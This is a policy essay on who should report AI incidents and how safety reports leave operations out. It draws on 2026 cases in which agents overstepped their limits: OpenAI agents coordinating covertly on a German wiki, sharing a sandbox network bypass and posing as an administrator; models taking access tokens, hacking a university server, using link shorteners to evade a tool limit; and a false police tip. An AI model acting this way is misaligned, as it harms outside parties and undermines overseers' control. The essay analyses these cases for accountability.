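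Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. An auditor may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common, government-appointed auditor, so six companies could hire six auditors who check different things.

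The controls include measures to ensure that models don't hack into other systems, so an auditor could well look at how a company supervises outside tests. If the auditor found an unreported attack, under the accord it would tell the board committee. This is a useful way to get the problem fixed, but the victim and the government might still not be told.

### Who should report?

One advantage of requiring the developer to report is that only the developer can fully investigate the model. Irregular would have needed much deeper access to do the work behind Anthropic's September findings. But OpenAI learned of both of its cases from the evaluators, so a reporting duty on OpenAI alone would have achieved nothing if the evaluators had stayed silent. OpenAI also could not tell from its own records that Anthropic's models had behaved similarly in the same environment.

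An evaluator can make that connection, since it may test several developers' models. AISI's disclosure shows how well this can work. Within a week of discovering its incident, AISI had published the number of runs, the models involved and the failures in its own set-up. Irregular's account came later and gave no count or dates. Irregular depends on developers for business and AISI does not, which may partly explain the difference, although two cases are too few to be sure.

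METR has shown that a private evaluator can be open about itself. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems and reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Yet a law that relied on evaluators to report would have gaps. California could impose a reporting duty on Irregular's work for a Californian developer, but it could hardly compel a British government institute to report to the state.

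Requiring both the developer and the evaluator to report would cover more of these cases but produce duplicate reports. Officials would have received separate accounts of the tests at Irregular from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular, though a shared case number would help match them. Comparing reports is also one of the few ways to check them. OpenAI's account supported AISI's figures, and the disagreement over how many test scenarios were involved at Irregular is visible only because both sides published.

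Developers and evaluators could instead name one reporter in their contract. This would take little extra work, because they already negotiate access and confidentiality before a test, and it would prevent each from assuming that the other had reported an incident. But the developer often has more bargaining power. It could name itself, forbid the evaluator from reporting incidents and then decide that one was too minor to disclose. The organisation under attack is not a party to the contract and may not even know that the test took place.

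The incidents of 2026 suggest that the evaluator and the developer should both have a duty to report, but different duties. The evaluator should tell the developer and the affected organisation the basic facts as soon as it has contained the problem. The developer can then file the report with the government and add an explanation of the model's behaviour later. A contract could settle practical details, such as how to share transcripts, but should not be able to stop the evaluator from going to officials.

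#### Would liability discourage testing?

An evaluator that reports an incident promptly may give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. The Record noted that the incidents at Irregular could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators. A large company can withstand a lawsuit more easily than a small research group can. To reduce their legal risk, evaluators might avoid tests that use the internet, which Irregular considers critical to some realistic simulations because real attackers use it too. A dangerous capability could then go unnoticed until after a model's release.

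There is little evidence so far that the incidents have deterred evaluators. Anthropic's outside cyber tests resumed under the new practices, and four organisations signed up to work inside OpenAI in November. But their willingness to continue is little evidence of how liability would affect them, since no court is known to have made an evaluator pay for a test that went wrong.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk by barring officials from basing a penalty on a prompt, honest report, while still letting victims claim for actual damage. They could also place more of the liability on developers, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. That might reassure an evaluator but alarm a developer asked to switch off its safeguards on someone else's computers. The developer might then allow such tests only on its own premises, where it would also control the transcripts and redactions.

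## Are deployments run by customers, partners or volunteers covered?

Most people who use a model are customers of the developer or of another company that has built a product on the model. A few run their own copies. The state reporting laws can apply to accidents involving any of these users, as they can to an affiliate's or a contractor's, but only once the developer knows about them. Coverage of third-party deployments therefore depends heavily on what the developer can see.

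### From hosted accounts to downloaded copies

A developer sees the most about how its AI is used when customers use its own hosted service, but it can still be wrong about who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access keys from its software vendors, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

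Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude on their cloud platforms, and Anthropic's disclosures can leave out this use. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* counts 14,825 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation for the first half of 2026. But Anthropic describes its detection tools only for its own services, so the count probably leaves out much of what happens on the cloud platforms. Anthropic's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act are narrower still, since they cover only certain features of its chat service, Claude.ai.

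Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. The developer can still filter requests as they arrive but can't search them later. Anthropic has ended this arrangement for its most capable models. A Hacker News discussion started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes the new rule, which applies to all traffic on "Mythos-class" models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. A developer can evidently use its terms to see more of what happens on a reseller's cloud.

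Thirty days is short, however. Anthropic took months to notice the incidents at Irregular. If a customer's agent had done the same things, Anthropic would normally have deleted the record before anyone looked for it.

Government deployments can be harder for a developer to monitor, because an agency may run the model on a secure network that the developer can't access. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the US government is one of the few recipients of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Wei and Heim note that White House memoranda from 2024, which the Trump administration replaced in 2025, required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. That requirement covered reports from companies to the government, but a developer that wants to include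 a government deployment in its risk report needs information from the agency.

The state laws can apply to a downloaded copy of a model, even though the developer cannot see or stop it. The category for stolen weights makes little sense for weights the developer has given away, but the loss-of-control category includes a user's loss of control. If a hobbyist's copy of a frontier model escaped control and killed someone, the developer would have to report it after finding out, perhaps from news coverage. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk must still report serious incidents.

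### When someone modifies the model

Many customers and volunteers fine-tune a model before they use it. In the EU, enough fine-tuning can make them the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that fine-tunes the model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than one third of the original amount, becomes the provider of its version. Because the original model has systemic risk, the start-up must report serious incidents to the AI Office. A bank that fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^24 operations, about 13 percent of the original amount, does not become a provider.

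The bank's position changes if it doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold under the guidelines is then one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The bank is above that figure, so the same work would make it a provider. Whether a customer has reporting duties can therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed about its training.

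Computing power is also a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model, so a volunteer who did this would fall far below the threshold. The original developer would remain the only provider with a duty to report, and might not know the altered copy existed.

### How a customer's report reaches the developer

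The EU's code of practice asks developers to consider searching press reports, social media, incident databases and other outside sources for incidents elsewhere. It also asks them to consider telling customers, users and people who modify the model how to report incidents to the developer or the authorities, but it does not require these groups to report anything to the developer.

The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If an employer finds that the software has unlawfully rejected women, it must tell the software's provider, which must report a serious incident to a national authority. Neither the employer nor the provider is expressly required to tell the developer of the underlying model. The developer might hear from the authority, or from a provider that wants the model fixed, but a contract that requires notice would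 be more dependable.

Individual users have fewer options. Anthropic gives them an email address for reporting safety issues and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Wei and Heim found that some developers had no such channel, and that existing forms did not always record what harm had occurred. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to let users report problems. Wei and Heim also cite an emergency room study in which healthcare providers identified new incidents most often, but patients and their families also helped identify them. By analogy, a developer that hears only from its large business customers will probably miss some failures.

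### Early access through Project Glasswing

Early-access partners can use models that the public can't, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Anthropic set up the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the first partners. Anthropic offers the partners and more than 40 other organisations up to $100 million in usage credits.

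Partners are to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". The page sets out no duty to tell Anthropic, a victim or a government if the model attacks the wrong system, though the partners' contracts may contain one. Confidentiality terms initially limited what partners could tell outsiders. In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings at their own discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reported that this permission covered sharing with regulators and the public, and that the participants included around 50 companies and the Pentagon.

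Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed. An early update covered the model's performance and the results of scanning thousands of open-source projects. In a later post, Anthropic wrote that every member had begun using the model at large scale within the first weeks. This information is useful to people who maintain software, but the number of flaws a model finds doesn't measure how often it went beyond the systems it had permission to test.

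Delaying some of the details is reasonable because users need time to update their software. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they disclose it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. But users' need for time seldom justifies withholding the basic fact that an agent attacked an outsider.

Mythos 5 partners use the model without its cyber safeguards, as AISI did in its test, so the test suggests what such a disclosure might need to include. By the end of August, Anthropic had published its practices for outside testers but was still writing matching ones for these partners. Partners may have fewer such incidents, though. Anthropic thinks cyber evaluations are unusually likely to cause them, because the tests reward persistence and run many thousands of times. A partner that scans its own code may also supervise the model more closely.

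Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top level of the programme described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme has three levels of access and is also available through linked cloud accounts. An earlier version of the page required participants to keep data retention on, so customers with no-retention agreements had to set up a separate workspace.

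Anthropic also wants partners to build Mythos-class models into the security products that hospitals and utilities already use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. If such a product took down a hospital's systems, the hospital would complain to the company that sold it, and Anthropic might not hear about the problem unless that company passed the complaint on.

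Scorah and Petras (2026) objected in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that the original partners included no AI accountability organisation, labour union or civil society group. Their complaint was about who had a say in handling the risks, but it also matters for disclosure, because if partners discuss failures only with each other, everyone who hears about a failure has a commercial or professional interest in keeping access to the model.

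### AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals such as raising money for charity. It began in April 2025 with four agents. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that it had since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

Paid staff at Sage, a US charity, operate the AI Village, so it is not a volunteer-run deployment. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a fundraising page last updated in June 2025, lists a team of three. The team's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave $550,000 for the wider AI Digest project, and several individuals also donated. The page names no AI developer as a funder, although the team hoped for research credits from model providers. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic,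 Google and others, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month, according to AI Village.

The agents have repeatedly bothered strangers. During two weeks in 2025, Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or made-up claims, though the agents had invented most of the addresses. Then, on Christmas Day, the organisers told the agents to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found the address of Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, in a public record of code changes and sent him a thank-you note, which made him furious. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, quoted AI Village's own summary, which mentions hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers.

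The organisers told the agents to stop sending such emails. Agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, so the organisers later added a tool that agents must use to get the recipient and text approved before contacting a stranger. Agents can still answer people who write to them first.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from AI Village's published transcripts. He found that some people blamed Anthropic because the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", though Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

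No developer's system card or risk report appears to mention AI Village. The emails fell far below any legal threshold for reporting, but knowing about them could still help a reader of a system card, because a model that contacts strangers in one deployment may do so in others. Inc. Russia described an experiment by Emergence AI in which ten Claude Opus 4.8 agents in a simulated town decided on their own to contact real people. Four people replied. The agents kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. Emergence AI ran only one such town for each model, so the experiment can't show that Claude is more prone to this than its rivals.

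A developer can choose to include evidence from deployments run by others. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 discussed a public stream, set up by a developer with no affiliation to Google, in which the model played a Pokémon game. Google described how the model's reasoning got worse when its Pokémon were in danger, a finding that would not have appeared in a report limited to Google's own tests.

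### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is free, open-source software for running a personal AI agent that can use a person's files, email and other programs. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, began it as a weekend project and told Fortune (2026) that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. He joined OpenAI in February 2026. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. OpenAI was already sponsoring the project by then, according to a Steinberger post quoted in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*.

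The resulting foundation is a US charity with paid staff and volunteer maintainers. OpenClaw describes it as independent but says Steinberger "keeps making the calls", especially technical ones, and leads an OpenAI team working on shared product improvements. OpenAI is a major donor and also supports the project's inference, the computing needed to run models. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent contribute engineering work.

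The foundation maintains the software, but users run the agents, usually on their own machines. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that these agents typically rely on an outside model such as Claude or GPT. A single deployment can therefore involve software from a charity that OpenAI helps fund, a model from Anthropic and a user's home computer.

Incidents have occurred at each of these points. *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, counts more than 1,800 exposed installations that leaked passwords and other sensitive data. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports from the public, records that hackers reportedly used a system built partly on OpenClaw to break into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 and copy more than 2,500 personnel records. It also includes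 a case in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored commands to stop. The database accurately lists Yue as both the person harmed and the deployer, but this gives readers no reason to look at the model's developer.

Anthropic's September misuse report lists OpenClaw installations among the targets that criminals attack by planting instructions for the agent to follow. No developer's report appears to cover the leaks, the Taiwanese break-in or the deleted emails as incidents in the use of its own model. For some of these incidents, the model involved isn't publicly known, so it isn't clear which developer should have reported them.

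### Control, support or knowledge?

Legislators could require a developer to cover a third-party deployment if the developer controls it, supports it with money or technology, or knows that something went wrong. These conditions give different results for the cases above. The last row of the table describes a version of OpenClaw that Nvidia offers with its own downloadable Nemotron models.

| Deployment | Control | Support | How the developer could learn of an incident |
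|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partner using Mythos | Anthropic can set conditions and cut off access | Usage credits | Retained traffic, or the partner |
| AI Village using Claude | Anthropic can cut off access | None listed in June 2025 | Public transcripts |
| OpenClaw user running a GPT model | OpenAI can cut off access | OpenAI funds the foundation | Traffic, if retained, or public reports |
| OpenClaw user running Nemotron | None after the download | Nvidia provides the model and security software | The user or public reports |

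If the law required full operational control, meaning the power to set and enforce rules for how the activity is run, it would exclude nearly all of these deployments. Anthropic can close AI Village's account but doesn't choose the agents' goals. Glasswing comes closest to meeting the test, because a developer can require certain precautions in return for access. If the power to cut off access were enough, the law would cover every customer of a hosted service.

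Support is easier to prove, since donations and credits leave records, and a developer that pays for risky work arguably ought to ask how it went. But a test based on support would be odd for OpenClaw, because OpenAI's donation helps maintain software that people also use with Claude. OpenAI could become responsible for reporting accidents that involve a competitor's model. The test would also exclude AI Village, where the evidence is public and easy to check. A developer might stop giving free access or money to outside projects if each gift came with a duty to report on the project.

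A test based on what the developer knows covers the widest range of cases. If OpenAI learns that an agent running its model has caused serious harm, it makes little difference whether the user was a bank or a hobbyist. But a developer can reduce its duties under this test by deleting logs and not asking questions. Legislators could limit this by requiring developers to look for incidents in deployments they control or support. For example, Anthropic would have to ask its Glasswing partners about incidents, but would have to report an accident at AI Village only if it heard about one.

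#### Privacy, numbers and open-source work

Requiring developers to look for incidents would mean more monitoring of customers. A commenter in lebovic's Hacker News thread noted that the traffic from a coding agent amounts to a customer's entire codebase. Forrester warned businesses that safety monitoring had moved closer to possible government access, because the 30-day retention period matched the period in a White House framework for sharing models before release. Privacy is a strong objection to making developers keep every conversation, but a much weaker one to making them report what they already know, since a report can describe an accident without including the customer's data.

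The number of users is also a problem. The OpenClaw Foundation says that people create 4.5 million new agents every week. If only one in 100,000 of those had an accident that needed investigation, one piece of software would produce 45 new cases a week. A developer could cope with a duty to investigate only if it were limited to serious harm and excluded minor accidents such as a deleted email.

A badly designed rule would hurt open-source projects most. A developer could try to use a flow-down clause to pass its reporting duty to everyone who builds on its model, but a volunteer has no compliance staff and may not know who uses the software. A project can't easily pass the duty on to its users either. OpenClaw's licence, for example, lets anyone use and change the code with almost no conditions, and a licence that required users to report accidents would probably no longer count as open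 source. Voluntary channels are more practical. According to OpenClaw, Tencent has set up a direct line between its security team and the project for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Model developers could do the same for accidents without making the volunteers answerable for them.

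## How are operations left out of safety reports?

A developer can run an operation itself, keep full records of it, and still publish a safety report that leaves it out. Every sentence in the report can be true, because each applies only to what is in scope. In 2026, reports omitted operations because of how the developer classified an event, when the report closed, which models it assessed, what staff had searched for, how serious they thought an event was, and what they redacted.

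### Classification: the agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, from the news agency dpa-AFX, explains that they were doing timed research tasks. Each task had several rounds, with far less time from the second round on, and some agents got questions that others had already answered. The agents used the wiki to tell each other about upcoming questions. OpenAI had meant them mostly to read the internet, not write to it, but the wiki's old software accepted edits by a route that the restrictions didn't block, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*.

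Willison dates the agents' first test edits to 11 May and their first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A moderator cleaned up on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". On 20 June, one agent posted a way around a network restriction in its sandbox, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it worked. Some agents posed as one of the site's administrators, using an almost identical username.

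The public learned of this in early September, when four outside researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) published their findings and Reuters reported on them. *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, published by Techzine, cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI may have known even earlier. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. tbreak reported that the researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the wiki repeatedly after the activity began. Whether OpenAI knew in June therefore depends partly on whether an employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

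An OpenAI spokesperson said the agents' activity on a dormant German wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in and would not have featured in any incident report on it, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The researchers agreed that different agents were involved, but OpenAI had published no other report that would have covered the wiki activity. State laws on critical safety incidents were also unlikely to apply, because the agents had stolen no weights and injured nobody.

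The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also exchanged information, through an internal OpenAI system, and OpenAI was slow to notice. Anyone studying that break-in would have wanted to know that another group of OpenAI's agents had been sharing ways around their restrictions a few weeks earlier. OpenAI treated the two events as separate because it sorted events by which agents took part.

The direct harm was mostly spam on a site that few people used, and staff were dealing with a much more serious breach. Those circumstances could justify a short notice in July and a full account later, but they are a weak reason for OpenAI to publish nothing until outsiders did.

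#### More websites, and a new process

Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that volunteers kept finding other places where the agents had gathered. Fortune (2026) counted 12 more websites. On one, a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, the agents made nearly 30 edits. On some text-sharing sites, they swapped more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A researcher also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times, exposing a user's access key in a publicly readable log.

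Fortune reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, responded to the delay by asking whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether the case proved that mandatory rules were needed.

After the researchers published, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and promised new guidelines for disclosing incidents that fall short of a conventional cyberattack. In September, it introduced a process that lets employees report worrying model behaviour and sets deadlines for disclosure. That month, it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

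An employee channel is a sensible answer to the wiki case because an engineer who sees something odd can report it without first deciding whether it is a security incident. The deadlines help most if they start when the employee reports the event. If they start only after someone decides the event deserves disclosure, a case can wait for weeks while managers discuss how to classify it.

The channel also misses anything employees don't notice. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that this was not a successful hack, and that the foundation, not OpenAI, discovered and reported the activity.

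### Coverage dates: what happened, and when anyone knew

Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to 15 July 2026. Anthropic lists its rule on coverage dates among the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy since the February report, so readers could see that a cut-off applied. Some cut-off is unavoidable because staff need time to write a long report and get it approved.

Risk reports can be up to six months apart, so an accident just after the coverage date might still not appear in one until February 2027. An event before the coverage date can also go unreported because nobody has found it. Anthropic has had incidents of both kinds.

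| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reaches real systems in a test | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Three incidents in tests at Irregular | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

The police tip came three days after the coverage date. The January incident happened well within the coverage period, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic did go past its cut-off when it raised its rating for harm from misaligned models, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, apparently including those it found in late July. This made the report more accurate but the cut-off less clear, because a reader who sees one event from late July may assume that the report includes the others.

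Standalone reports disclose incidents sooner, but their first versions also tend to be incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both later admitted that their summer incidents had gone further than they first reported (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). If developers stated when each event happened and when they learned of it, readers could tell a period without incidents from one that nobody had yet examined.

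### Which models a report assesses

Anthropic's policy lets it leave an internal model out of its risk reports unless it judges the model significantly riskier than earlier ones. The August report's introduction includes a note on unreleased models. The report's misalignment assessment focuses on Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and covers all other models in about a page.

The policy makes sense if danger rises with capability. A developer may train many experimental models, and a stronger model can do better almost anything a weak one can do. Assessing every model would take staff time away from the most dangerous ones.

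But more capable models aren't always more likely to overstep. The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released the year before. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an internal research model attacked outside systems in the tests at Irregular. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased research model submitted a real government form. Neither article names the research model. Both might be describing Model 2, or two different models that the August report never assessed, and outsiders have no way to check.

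A developer could easily close this gap by giving each internal model a stable label, as Anthropic did with "Model 2", and using that label in every document. Readers could then match an incident to a risk assessment without learning anything about how the model works.

### What the search looked for

Many safety statements are based on a search of transcripts and cover only what was searched. Anthropic said in its 31 August post that it had run automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, looking for models that had broken out of a sandbox or found a fault in its configuration. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach something it shouldn't. Models had used various configuration faults, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

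By then, the false police tip had been in Anthropic's records for six weeks. The search was not designed to find it, because Haiku 4.5 had already been released and its task involved visiting real web pages, so there was no sandbox boundary to break. The August statement was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it to mean that Anthropic's models had not affected anyone outside the company.

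In a follow-up letter about the July search, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. The January case showed that there were others. The office also asked how an Anthropic model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding.

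#### The October review

On 9 October, Anthropic published the results of a broader search in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), one of a series of standalone reports it publishes between system cards and risk reports. Its review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests in which the internet was supposed to be off. Anthropic later extended the review to tests that use real websites, such as web searches, and then to internal use and training environments with internet access, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

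The wider search found four kinds of behaviour:

- **Running commands on a server.** Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. It found a script on the site that would hand over any file requested, used it to read the script's own code, discovered a flaw there, and ran its calculations on the university's server.
- **Submitting real forms.** In one test, the practice copy of a government form failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model went to the real site and submitted the form there. In another, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but expected one more confirmation page and submitted several times.
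- **Getting around access limits.** Mythos 5 took working access tokens (codes that unlock a service) from a settings file on a local government's map site and queried the server directly. While helping a company researcher, it also used a token to query a state agency's database without paying the fee.
- **Shortening web addresses.** Several models used free link-shortening services to evade a length limit in Anthropic's web-fetching tool. The limit was there to block unwanted actions, including attacks through long addresses.

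One of the access-limit cases came from ordinary work inside the company, which only the wider search covered. A search of evaluations alone would have missed it.

Anthropic said it withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because the organisations had asked not to be named. It did notify each affected government agency and brief the White House. The risk of exposing weaknesses is a strong reason not to name the university, whose server might still have had the flaw. It is a weaker reason not to name an organisation whose form worked as intended, although that organisation may have other reasons for wanting to avoid publicity.

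#### The Philadelphia tip

The Philadelphia police department chose to name itself. Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects information about unsolved killings. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change that view.

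According to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, the model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and stopped the automated testing that day. It told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. @IT dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The site had marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

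The nine-day delay is harder to excuse than the 72-day delay. A company searching millions of transcripts will find some things late, but it can telephone the police the same day it finds a false lead in a murder case and finish its technical checks afterwards. Anthropic planned to publish on 9 October, but the police released their own account first, citing "full government transparency and accountability".

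### How serious an event must be

Anthropic's September search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar or greater severity than the four it already knew about. In October, it published other cases that it described as significantly less severe from the standpoint of alignment and security, so the two statements can both be true.

A developer's standpoint affects what it reports. A developer looking for loss of control asks how far a model went beyond its limits and what it could have done if it were more capable. Filling in a public form is a small matter by this measure. The Philadelphia police were thinking about victims' families and detectives' time. In their statement, they stressed the seriousness of fabricated information presented as if it came from a witness, and called the delay "unacceptable". If they had set the threshold for reporting, Anthropic would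 probably have had to report the tip as soon as it found it.

Minor events can also be useful as evidence. Anthropic described most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Several such cases across different models and settings suggest a tendency that would be hard to see in one case, and the more serious incidents at Irregular had also involved models that carried on when they should have stopped. If a developer reports only the cases that are serious by themselves, readers won't see the pattern.

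Thresholds for judging models can change as well. The August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to apply to models that significantly help attackers, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. It now applies only to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. The new threshold appears to be higher, so a model that met the old one could fall below it without becoming any safer. Anthropic did announce the change near the front of the report, where a reader comparing it with February's would find it.

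### Redaction

A developer that redacts a passage has usually already decided that the matter is relevant. In its February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, Anthropic said it redacted text on two grounds, that it would directly increase the risk of misuse or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The first ground clearly applies to a description of how to get past a safeguard. Under the second, the company weighs its own commercial interest against the public's, which is a good reason to have somebody else check.

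Redactions also differ in how much they reveal about what is missing. The table of contents in Anthropic's February risk report includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", between a section on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. A reader can tell that an appendix was removed, but not whether it listed suppliers or described a break-in.

A more important gap appeared in August. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and published the model's review of how honest the report's section on misalignment was. According to iXBT, the review called the section mostly candid but found three faults: part of the text was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and the most informative incident was missing. The review argued that Anthropic could have described that incident in abstract form.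 Anthropic called the criticism fair.

Mythos 5 is hardly an independent reviewer, since Anthropic trained it and chose what it could read, and the section under review was partly about Mythos 5 itself. Still, its criticism was specific and unwelcome, and Anthropic accepted it. An abstract account might have included the type of task, the safeguard that failed and how long the problem lasted, without the technical steps. Anthropic gave such an account in October, when it described an attack on a university server without naming the university. Perhaps the omitted incident was so unusual that any description would have identified it, but then it is unclear why Anthropic agreed with the criticism.

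#### What outside reviewers can check

Outside reviewers can judge whether a redaction makes a report misleading. For its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) showed reviewers the redacted text and asked them to comment on the redactions. For the February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

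Reviewers had less material in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment solely on the internal version of the report and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for evaluators.

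A reviewer who reads the internal version can compare it with the public one, but this won't reveal an operation that is missing from both. METR could not have found the contractors' unfiltered conversations by reading February's report, because Anthropic had not thought to include those platforms. To find such a gap, a reviewer needs something else to compare the report with, such as a list of every system that runs the company's models.

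### Why the counts of incidents differ so much

OpenAI disclosed six reports in September. California sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which the state considers a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state alleges 80 cases. Press reports have put the number under investigation in the tens of thousands. These three figures may not count the same thing, so the differences between them may not represent concealed cases.

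The size of the wiki case depends on what is counted. The researchers found about 18,000 posts across several public wikis, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone. With the 12 websites that Fortune added, the same activity could count as one incident, 13 affected sites or thousands of separate actions. Anthropic's figures also depend on the unit. The 20 visa applications fall under just one of the four categories in its October report. All 20 were incomplete, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet that summarised Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company's website as one incident, although it took place in four separate runs.

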